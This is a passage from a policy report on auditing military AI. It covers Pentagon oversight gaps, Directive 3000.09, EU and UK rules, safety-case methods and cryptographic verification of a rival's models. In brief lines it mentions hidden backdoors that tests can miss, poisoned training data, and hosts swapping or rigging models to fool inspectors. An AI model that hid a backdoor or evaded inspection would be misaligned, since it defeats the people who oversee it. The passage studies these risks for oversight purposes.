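The Responsible AI Division, part of CDAO, was supposed to help with such problems. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). With 378 known projects, that is 126 per staff member. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The division also has a mixed role, which CDAO officials described as speeding up AI adoption, partly by building trust through rigorous testing and partly by removing policy barriers.

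The council where the services and agencies discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble learning what others were doing.

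In April 2026, CDAO's records showed that the department had finished 35 of the 64 tasks, or 55%, in nearly four years. It had aimed to finish 56% by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). To meet the last target, it needed to finish another 19 by the end of September. CDAO also had no way to measure whether the finished tasks were changing how anyone built or used AI, and it could count a new policy as complete even if no project followed it.

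GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter with a set meeting schedule and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, and GAO set no deadline. The department has a mixed record on earlier recommendations. According to GAO, it carried out one by writing accountability principles into its 2023 AI strategy. But when GAO asked for a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce, the department agreed only in part. It later promised to classify the jobs by September 2026, and GAO had heard nothing more by September 2025. The October report suggests that Congress order the department to carry out the older recommendations.

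### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a stricter process for some autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates Directive 3000.09, the policy that governs them, to November 2012, and the current version is from January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input.

Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous ones, which attack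 only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against missiles are also exempt, which probably covers a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

The directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Developers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask the operator. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. After a change to the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

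These are sensible rules, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. An auditor can therefore check that the reviewers discussed human judgment, but has no threshold for deciding whether they were right.

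It can also be hard to tell which weapons need a review. The Altius drone can reportedly find and track targets by itself, but the chief executive of its manufacturer, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each attack. Based on that description, the Pentagon could treat it as semi-autonomous. If a commander later let it attack without approval, it would become an autonomous weapon with no change to its code. An auditor would have to check both what a weapon's software can do and how troops use it.

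Software like Maven and Claude, which suggested targets in the Iran campaign, is normally outside the senior review because a person approves each target before a weapon is involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes redefining a weapon system to include the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it. The review would then cover this software, but reviewers would have much more to examine, including databases like the one that misclassified the school in Minab.

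In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026 and yearly reviews after that. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the tight schedule. He warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in a country that hosts American forces, in the hope that the country would restrict or expel those forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the existing reviews.

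No update appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, so the update is probably late, though the department may have issued it without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators may know whether an update exists.

### A smaller test office and a 30-day target

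In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from more than 90 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and described the lost functions as redundant. The armed services have their own testers, so the order did not end operational testing, but it left fewer people outside the services to check their tests. The order came less than six months after the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

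The Department of War (2026) then published the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It directs CDAO to get the latest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, and several other things. This could mean that tests are the obstacle, or that something else is delaying them. A shortage of test ranges would be worth fixing on either reading. In a speech about the strategy, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called barriers to testing and contracting "operational risks" and promised to remove them.

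The department argues that an enemy will not wait. Commercial models improve so quickly that a careful two-year evaluation would leave soldiers with a model far worse than the one any civilian could use. Hegseth concluded that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This can be true even if safety is the only concern. If last year's model misses 4% of threats in intercepted messages and this year's misses 1%, then during every month of delay analysts go without some warnings the newer model would have given them. The strategy also calls for trials with troops and for feedback within days, which could uncover faults that laboratory tests would miss.

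But a commander cannot know that the new model misses only 1% unless somebody has tested it on those messages. The strategy calls for measurements of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", but not specifically for an error rate. High usage would be poor evidence of quality, since people who trust a model too much also use it often.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal commentary on the strategy, objects that the waiver board turns oversight from a minimum standard into something officials can negotiate away. It also argues that the "any lawful use" contract term moves responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government. If so, the Pentagon took on more of that responsibility soon after halving its most independent group of testers.

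The under secretary for research and engineering now has several of the jobs that SUBSAFE's designers kept apart. The under secretary runs the waiver board, has overseen CDAO and its Responsible AI Division since August 2025, and takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. The operational test office is outside that chain of command, which makes its lost staff harder to replace.

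The board cannot waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI tenets are department policy. Congress could prevent the board from waiving similar rules by enacting them into law. A Senate panel has approved some such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Claims-based assurance under a deadline

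Claims-based assurance could help testers work faster by reducing how often they must plan an evaluation from scratch. Developers state what must be true for a system to be acceptable, break that into smaller, testable claims, and attach the evidence for each. Powell and Oswald's assurance case for British security bodies is similar.

Suppose the Army wants a model to label vehicles in drone images. The main claim might be that crews can safely rely on the labels in a particular region. It would depend on smaller claims:

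- The model labels fewer than 1% of civilian lorries as military vehicles.
- It still meets that limit when nets or trees partly hide a vehicle.
- Crews reject at least three-quarters of the wrong labels.
- The installed model is the one that passed the tests.

Testers can check the last claim in minutes by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. They can check the first two through continuous benchmarking, which means running the same measurements on every new version and on samples of live work. They would need about 2,300 images for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. A computer can label that many quickly, and testers already know the right answers.

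Testing the claim about crews takes much longer. If each practice session includes five wrong labels, testers need 60 sessions to collect 300. At three sessions a day, that takes 20 working days, or four weeks, which is nearly all of a 30-day target. If crews rejected 80% of the 300, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, or more if the same few crews took part repeatedly. Testers could skip this work when a new model made mistakes very similar to the old one's, but they would have to run the benchmark first to find that out.

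Claims-based assurance saves less time for a retrained model than for a repaired submarine, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input. Testers can reuse the claims and the images, but not the old results, so they would save time mostly on planning.

A benchmark also becomes less useful over time, because suppliers may adjust their models to do well on it and an enemy may change its camouflage. Testers would have to keep some images secret and regularly add new ones from recent operations. Frequent releases also make it more likely that an inadequate model passes by luck. If a supplier submits 12 inadequate versions in a year and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), assuming fresh images for each test. Each version would therefore have to meet a stricter limit than a single release would.

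The people who write the claims may leave out the awkward ones. The Nimrod team's safety case was long but described fire protection that did not exist. Somebody outside the programme would need to add missing claims, examine the evidence and be able to stop deployment. The operational test office is the obvious choice, but its 46 people cannot do this for 378 projects on top of their other work. They could start with systems that identify targets and leave the services to check less dangerous ones. A model that drafts routine emails needs few claims, so a 30-day target is reasonable. For the vehicle model, the deadline should start when the testers receive the new version, and crews should keep the old version if the testers miss it.

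### Auditing the office or the model

A file of claims and test results would also give GAO something new to audit. Government auditors now mostly examine management. For a 2026 review of 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, GAO studied policies and interviewed senior officials, then recommended that the agencies collect and share the lessons. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* processes, published in redacted form, covers CDAO's procedures for governing and buying AI and makes two recommendations. By publication, the inspector general had verified the action on one, while action on the other was still only agreed or proposed.

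Management audits can catch important faults. One might have found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had not read the reports, and GAO did find three projects whose respondents did not know if anyone would monitor the AI. But these audits cannot measure how often a model labels an ambulance as a military vehicle. The operational test office is the watchdog best placed to measure that, but its main legal power applies to major weapons rather than to most software.

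GAO has used the Pentagon's own tests to report on how secret systems behave. In 2018 it reviewed several years of cybersecurity tests on weapons under development. In one test, two people broke into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. GAO published this result without naming the weapon. It could publish error rates for military AI in the same way, but only if the Pentagon keeps enough testers to measure them.

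## The European Union's military exemption and Britain's defence AI rules

The Pentagon's waiver board can set aside many American rules on military AI because they are department policy rather than law. The European Union requires AI safety checks by law, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Britain has no comparable law, but its Ministry of Defence (MOD) has put many of the same checks into a directive for its own staff. It is too early to tell whether either approach works. Companies do not have to meet the EU's main requirements until December 2027, and the MOD's 2025 progress report names no system that its staff have assessed.

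### What the AI Act requires of civilian systems

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include programs that screen job applicants or assess evidence for the police, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. Four of the requirements resemble parts of an audit:

- The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. It has to keep doing this while the system is in use.
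- The system must log events automatically, and the supplier and user must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it. Designers also have to help them stay alert to automation bias.
- The system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements, before it goes on sale.

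Suppliers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. Outside assessors mainly examine some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check. National authorities can inspect the documents later and fine a supplier up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there is no record yet of how many faults the assessments find.

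### Why the Act leaves out armed forces

The exclusion, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 2*, covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies to private contractors as well as armed forces.

EU lawmakers gave two reasons for the military exemption in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and they considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. The first reason concerns who has the power to make rules, not whether logs or risk management would suit an army.

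The second reason would be stronger if international law required similar checks. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found few international obligations that directly affect what armed forces buy. The main one is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. States that have joined the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, or of a new means or method of warfare. The protocol does not define "new" or "weapon", so it is unclear whether a state must repeat the review each time a supplier retrains a model. A program that only recommends targets might not count as a weapon. Article 36 also does not require states to keep logs or measure an error rate.

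Many AI systems have both civilian and military users. Suppose a company sells a program that recognises faces in drone video to an army and a border police force. The company must meet the Act's requirements because one of its customers is civilian. The police also have duties as users, but the army does not. If the company had built the program for the army alone and the police had borrowed it later, the police would have to make sure it complied. A company could probably avoid the requirements for its military product by selling the army a separate version, even if the two versions shared most of their code.

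An army that buys the shared version could ask for the documents the company prepared for civilian regulators. Powell and Oswald expect suppliers to offer EU conformity assessments as evidence to British security bodies too. These documents would be useful, but an assessment of how the program recognises faces at a border crossing would not cover how it performs when an enemy jams the drone's video link.

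It can also be difficult to tell whether the Act covers a system. Catching a terrorist may be a matter of national security, which the Act excludes, or of ordinary policing, which it covers. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling could narrow it. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to a British requirement that telecoms companies give data to intelligence agencies. A similar ruling on AI would be more likely to affect commercial surveillance software than weapons.

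### Who approves military AI in Britain

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. Its public part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers uses ranging from recognising objects in surveillance images to handling personnel questions with a language model. It excludes search engines and low-risk office tools.

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure suitable checks are in place. Each organisation's board must also send a yearly assurance statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials.

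Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who approves the use. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. The second permanent under secretary, or occasionally a minister, decides on severe and critical risks. Uses in weapons, and novel or contentious uses, get special attention.

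This is a sensible way to concentrate senior officials' time, but teams have to rate the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming the safeguards work. Suppose a targeting aid makes a wrong recommendation 5% of the time. A team that expects operators to catch nine in ten mistakes would rate the risk using an error rate of 0.5%. If operators catch only half, the real rate is 2.5%, and the project may have gone to too junior an official. The Nimrod safety case similarly relied on fire protection that did not exist. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the ratings work, because the ministry has not released its risk assessment toolkit to the public.

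All of the approvers are inside the MOD. For large or ethically risky projects, the directive recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent way of checking the ethics work. The ethics manager may also hold another job in the same organisation, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough. These checks are weaker than those for military aircraft. A drone flown by AI would still need a safety case under the Military Aviation Authority's rules, but a program that suggests targets to an officer at a desk may have no equivalent regulator.

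| | AI Act, for civilian high-risk systems | JSP 936, for British defence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Supplier's duty while the system is in use | Required from the start of a project; the rating determines who approves |
| Logging | Automatic; logs normally kept at least six months | Performance monitoring required, but no explicit duty to log outputs |
| Human oversight | People can interpret, override and stop the system | Teams must show who is responsible and where people exercise control |
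| Check before use | Usually by the supplier | Tests on separate data, then internal approval |
| Enforcement | National authorities can impose fines | The ministry must halt a system that presents unacceptable risks |

Other MOD policies may require the logs that British investigators would need after a mistake like the Minab strike.

### Evidence and explanations under JSP 936

The directive's testing rules are more demanding than its rules on independence. Developers must keep separate datasets for training a model, testing it during development and verifying it at the end, and a separate team uses the verification data. They must test the model throughout the conditions it was designed for, including realistic rare cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. If they retrain it, they must check both its old and new behaviour. When the armed forces adopt a civilian robot or autonomous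 vehicle, they must identify the difference between the conditions it was built for and those of military use, which the MOD calls the "military delta". They must also test for any loss of performance.

Developers who cannot trace learned behaviour to detailed requirements, a problem DO-178C also raises, must show that the training method and data together meet the intent of the original requirement. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the people responsible for the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. When AI replaces a person, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before, but to support this it would need to know how often people made the same mistake.

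The directive does not require an explanation for every output. It states that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms people can understand, and concludes: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It recommends, but does not require, that developers make models interpretable enough for their users. This position is reasonable because a ministry that had to explain every output could not use most neural networks, but tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. The MOD requires teams to analyse threats such as poisoned training data, and forbids using AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

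A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply are supposed to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS

JSP 936 contains many requirements for evidence but no single method for turning that evidence into an argument. The University of York has developed one, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines reusable patterns for safety arguments with a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and describes six stages that produce 34 items of evidence.

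Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed boat to find mines with sonar and will accept missing no more than 1% of them. Its developers could follow the six stages like this:

1. They define where the boat will work and what the model contributes. The boat might pass over each area twice.
2. They turn the 1% limit into a requirement for the model. If the two passes were independent, the model could miss 10% of mines on each (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if silt hides 2% of the mines from both passes, no model could meet the limit, and the boat would need another sensor.
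3. They collect sonar images and justify the claim that these represent the mines and seabeds the boat will encounter.
4. They train the model and record the reasons for its design and settings.
5. A separate team tests it on images the developers have not used.
6. They install it on the boat, check that it works with the real sonar, and monitor it for conditions unlike those in the training data.

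At each stage, the developers use a pattern to connect the evidence to a claim about safety. A reviewer could then notice, for instance, that the developers had no images of half-buried mines. This improves on the British military safety cases that contained evidence but no argument. The method is usable now because nobody has to understand the network's weights. It helps less if an enemy lays a new type of mine after the tests.

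There is little public evidence that armed forces use AMLAS. JSP 936 does not mention it, although the MOD took its criteria for good training data (relevant, complete, balanced and accurate) from a paper co-written by two of AMLAS's developers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is closer to defence because it cites British military safety standards, but it offers templates rather than a completed safety case for a military system. Defence contractors may be using AMLAS in unpublished safety cases.

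### Getting evidence from suppliers

Much of the evidence for a British safety case would come from the company that built the model. The MOD requires its teams to make suppliers demonstrate their competence, and to document where all training and test data came from. It also warns that teams may have to arrange extra assurance themselves if a supplier's evidence is insufficient.

Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities about how security bodies could obtain better evidence. Many AI developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its limits, but suppliers tend to use them to promote the product. Powell and Oswald's assurance case is a longer "system card", in which suppliers support their claims with evidence. For example, a supplier would have to explain why it chose its accuracy measure and list the sources of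 its data, hardware and computing power. One group would fill in the card, and a separate group would assess it.

They would use contracts to obtain what suppliers are reluctant to volunteer:

- The customer, or an independent auditor, could carry out audits and spot-checks. A trusted third party could hold the supplier's secret material for the auditors to examine.
- The supplier would have to report faults and fix them.
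- Somebody would have to preserve a time-stamped copy of the system when it causes harm.

The last clause would preserve the version that investigators need if an air strike is mistaken. All three clauses are easier to negotiate before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale.

The people Powell and Oswald interviewed generally did not consider independent oversight bodies essential to this process. Powell and Oswald warn that internal assessors may judge their own work too leniently, and suggest bringing in staff from industry. These staff would know the technology, but the ministry would have to keep them from assessing their own employers' products.

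The three case studies for the system card are hypothetical, and Powell and Oswald recommend trying the card on real systems. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, already has a simpler process. It created software called Bailo to store model cards and put each one through a technical review and a policy review. The software is public, but its existence doesn't show that the reviews catch bad models.

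### What armed forces have reported

The best public evidence on how JSP 936 works is MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first statements from the senior officers. Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, including the Army, the Navy, the RAF and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its progress as "formative" and said the most significant problem was a shortage of qualified people. Organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms, and Powell and Oswald likewise emphasise contracts.

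According to the summary, the senior officers do not test or certify AI systems. It gives no error rates and does not mention any project that the MOD stopped or sent back. The MOD could publish the number of projects at each risk level, and how many its approvers rejected, without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the frontrunners in applying the policy, according to minutes from the MOD (2024). They were due to brief the ministry's ethics panel, which includes outside critics but only gives advice. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how the MOD expects developers to provide evidence and assurance.

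The ministry is also trying to test suppliers' claims itself. Goussac and Boulanin describe the AI Model Arena, a pilot launched with the British company Advai in November 2025 to compare models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. They report no results from it. The ministry's 2024 procurement policy limits digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five, but does not explicitly explain how its commitments on responsible AI fit into those deadlines.

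Ukraine buys much faster. Its Brave1 marketplace lets military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Units can learn within days whether a drone hits its targets, useful evidence that a peacetime ministry lacks, but they may learn much less about how often the drone would attack the wrong vehicle.

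In the United States, a 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring, and what to do when a system cannot meet the department's ethical principles. A year later, the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin could not determine from public documents how the department reconciled the programme with the plan, and had difficulty establishing how any of the three countries applies its principles when it buys AI.

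They recommend that states publish their requirements for suppliers, including acceptable error rates, test methods and required documents. Companies could then design to meet them from the start, and legislators could see what standard a ministry had set. Some thresholds would have to stay secret, because an enemy who knew how much jamming a drone had to withstand could plan to exceed it. A limit on how often a model may mistake a civilian lorry for a military one would be much safer to publish.

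## Checking a rival state's military AI

A rival state's inspectors cannot obtain the clearances that let domestic auditors examine secret weapons. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because a treaty limiting warheads might require one country to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Some of their solutions carry over to AI. A country can now prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without disclosing the model, and doing so takes far less computation than it used to. It is much harder to prove that a weapon runs that same model.

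### Information barriers

American and Russian inspectors have traditionally counted missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. A treaty on stored warheads would require measuring the warheads' radiation, which would reveal secret design details. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

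The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the light reflects a real measurement. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, ask who supplies the device and who handles it last. Most projects have concluded that the host would supply it, but the host could then hide a switch that turns the light green. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply it instead. The host would run the inspection and release the results only after taking the device apart to look for tricks.

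The device also needs a rule for judging what it measures. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2012 paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* compared two kinds. An attribute test checks agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a host who knows the threshold also knows which fakes will pass. A template test compares the object with a reference warhead. This test is harder to fool, but the reference warhead is itself secret.

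### The zero-knowledge protocol

In 2014 the same three researchers published a template test in *Nature* that avoids measuring the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector places a warhead between a neutron source and a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts is a picture of the design. The host therefore loads each detector beforehand with the complement of the reference warhead's count:

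preload = *N*max − reference count

final count = preload + inspected item's count.

If the inspected item matches the reference, every detector ends at about *N*max, the count it would have shown with nothing in the beam. Suppose *N*max is 1,200 and the reference warhead lets 700 counts through to one detector. The host preloads 500, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. A fake that lets 800 through brings it to 1,300. Random variation in the total is about √1,200, or 35, so the extra 100 would stand out. The inspector can examine the final counts freely, because a genuine item gives about *N*max at every detector whatever its design.

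The host could cheat by preparing a preload that matches a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns each set of detectors to an object after the host has prepared all the detectors. With one reference and one other item, a cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection, and that chance halves with each repetition. With 25 items and one reference, a single fake has a 1 in 26 chance of being paired with the preload that matches it, so the inspector would catch the host 96% of the time.

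In a physical test reported in 2016, researchers at Princeton used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead, and seven detectors filled with a gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. The researchers added up ten exposures for each arrangement of cubes, with an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

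An arrangement identical to the reference produced a flat result, with deviations no larger than chance alone would produce 47% of the time. For three altered arrangements, that probability was below one in a quadrillion. The fourth, subtler alteration replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, and chance would produce a result at least that uneven 1.3% of the time. A 1% threshold would miss this substitution, while a 5% threshold would catch it but produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time when testing 25 genuine items (1 − 0.95²⁵). Longer exposures would help, since quadrupling the counts would double the difference relative to the noise.

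### The reference warhead

The protocol shows only that the objects are alike, so they could all be fakes. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues for Sandia National Laboratories (an American nuclear weapons laboratory), pointed out that every item a host declared could match an empty container. Inspectors need some other reason to believe that the reference object is a real warhead. They might pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country would not arm its missiles with fakes, and then guard it between inspections.

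Marleau and colleagues also found that mistakes could leak secrets. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the preload, from which the inspector could work out the reference pattern. A slight misalignment would reveal edges inside the warhead, and small errors that revealed nothing individually could add up over many inspections. They thought the inspector's late choice was one of the most valuable parts of the idea and could also improve other kinds of inspection.

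Princeton University (2016) acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead, and how to use neutron beams safely on real weapons. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that compared the isotopes in two objects as well as their shapes. It is also a template test, so it needs a trusted reference.

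### Fingerprints and sealed tests for AI

Suppose two rivals keep automated air-defence batteries near a shared border. To avoid shooting down airliners, they agree to use only models that mistake fewer than one airliner in 1,000 for a military aircraft. But neither will hand over its model, because the other could search it for ways to disguise a bomber.

The host would start by fixing which model it is talking about. It can publish a cryptographic commitment,

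*c* = *H*(*r*, *W*),

where *W* is the file of weights, *r* is a long random number that the host keeps secret, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. The string reveals practically nothing about the weights, and the host cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. The random number prevents a rival from testing guesses. Without it, a rival who suspected that the host was using a freely available model could hash that model and compare the strings.

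This works like a template test without the noise, because two copies of a model are identical to the last bit and there are no manufacturing differences to allow for. But retraining changes the string completely, even if it barely changes the model's behaviour, so each new version needs a new commitment. The string also has the empty-container problem, since it could belong to a poor model, or to a good one that the host never intends to put in a battery.

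Secure hardware can connect the commitment to a test result. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) describes a way to test civilian models in trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer and encrypt its memory. The model's owner and the auditor load the weights, the test code and the test data. The hardware runs the test, then signs and publishes the result. The owner can keep the weights secret from the auditor, who can keep the test questions secret from the owner.

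This is an information barrier for software, and the two sides would again argue about who supplied it. A Chinese inspector would have reason to distrust a signature from an American chip, and vice versa. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into chips.

### Proving a model's answer

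A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced a given output without relying on trusted hardware. The host proves that it knows weights *W* that match the commitment *c* and give output *y* for input *x*. The inspector checks the proof without seeing *W*. In *NanoZK* (2026), the host runs the model and publishes a hash of the numbers passed from each layer to the next. It then proves separately that each layer's calculation is correct. The inspector checks that the hashes link each layer's proof to the next and that the weights belong to the announced model.

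The order of steps matters, as it does with warheads. The host has to commit to its model before the inspector reveals the test inputs, or it could train a special model to pass. The host still sees the inputs when it runs them, so the inspector needs new inputs for the next version of the model.

Until recently these proofs were too slow for much practical use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. The paper's method takes milliseconds because it checks only part of the calculation, but it discloses the weights used in that part. A company checking its cloud provider might accept this disclosure, but a defence ministry probably would not, since a rival could collect more weights with every check.

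*Sable* (November 2026) compares how long the newest systems take per weight per token (a word or part of a word). The table applies those rates to a model that uses 32 billion weights per token and processes 1,000 tokens per test. By the 3/*n* rule, a model would have to pass 3,000 tests without a failure to show that it meets the agreed limit of one failure in 1,000.

| System | Trillionths of a second per weight and token | One test | 3,000 tests | Hides the weights? |
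|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | About 16 minutes | About 34 days | Yes |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | About 18 seconds | About 15 hours | Yes |
| Sable | 0.48–0.75 | About 15–24 seconds | About 13–20 hours | No |

The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different chips and models. Sable's overhead per active weight was also higher on a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Still, 15 hours is a reasonable time for an arms-control inspection, and a model that classifies radar tracks would probably be much smaller than this one. Proving every decision during a battle would be impractical if each proof took 18 seconds, but a battery could save its inputs so that the host could prove the answers afterwards.

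Researchers are also developing proofs of how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that committing to a model's weights and proving the covered calculations for a 512-token sample takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with 13 billion weights would take about half an hour. Such a proof could support the host's claim about the training it declared, but the host might have trained another version without declaring it.

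### From the tested model to the weapon

Even a perfect proof about the committed model would not establish which model a battery is running. An inspector could choose a battery at random, much as a warhead inspector might choose a missile, and check whether its computer produces the same fingerprint. The computer would have to be trustworthy, because a rigged one could store the approved model, hash it on request and use another for targeting. The host could also replace the model after the inspector left, which may take only a file transfer, whereas replacing a warhead requires people, vehicles and a secure workshop.

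Confirming that a state has deleted a banned model is equally hard. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a warhead and account for the plutonium, but even if they watch a technician erase a model, a copy may remain on a drive in another building.

The agreement might also depend on things outside the model. For example, a setting in the ordinary software around the model may determine whether a battery fires without an operator's approval. A proof that the model gave the right answer for a radar track does not show that the track came from a real radar. Tests on ordinary tracks could also miss a backdoor.

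Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a country declares and looking for what it doesn't. They propose six largely independent layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect countries could get around the first three until much more research is done. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

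One verification proposal covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It could help to verify an agreement on training frontier models, which requires large data centres that are difficult to hide, but a country could train an air-defence classifier with far less equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can enter without seeing other secrets. That is good advice for new civilian data centres, but it does not help inspectors check models that armed forces run on their own classified networks.

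### Why inspections can endanger the inspected state

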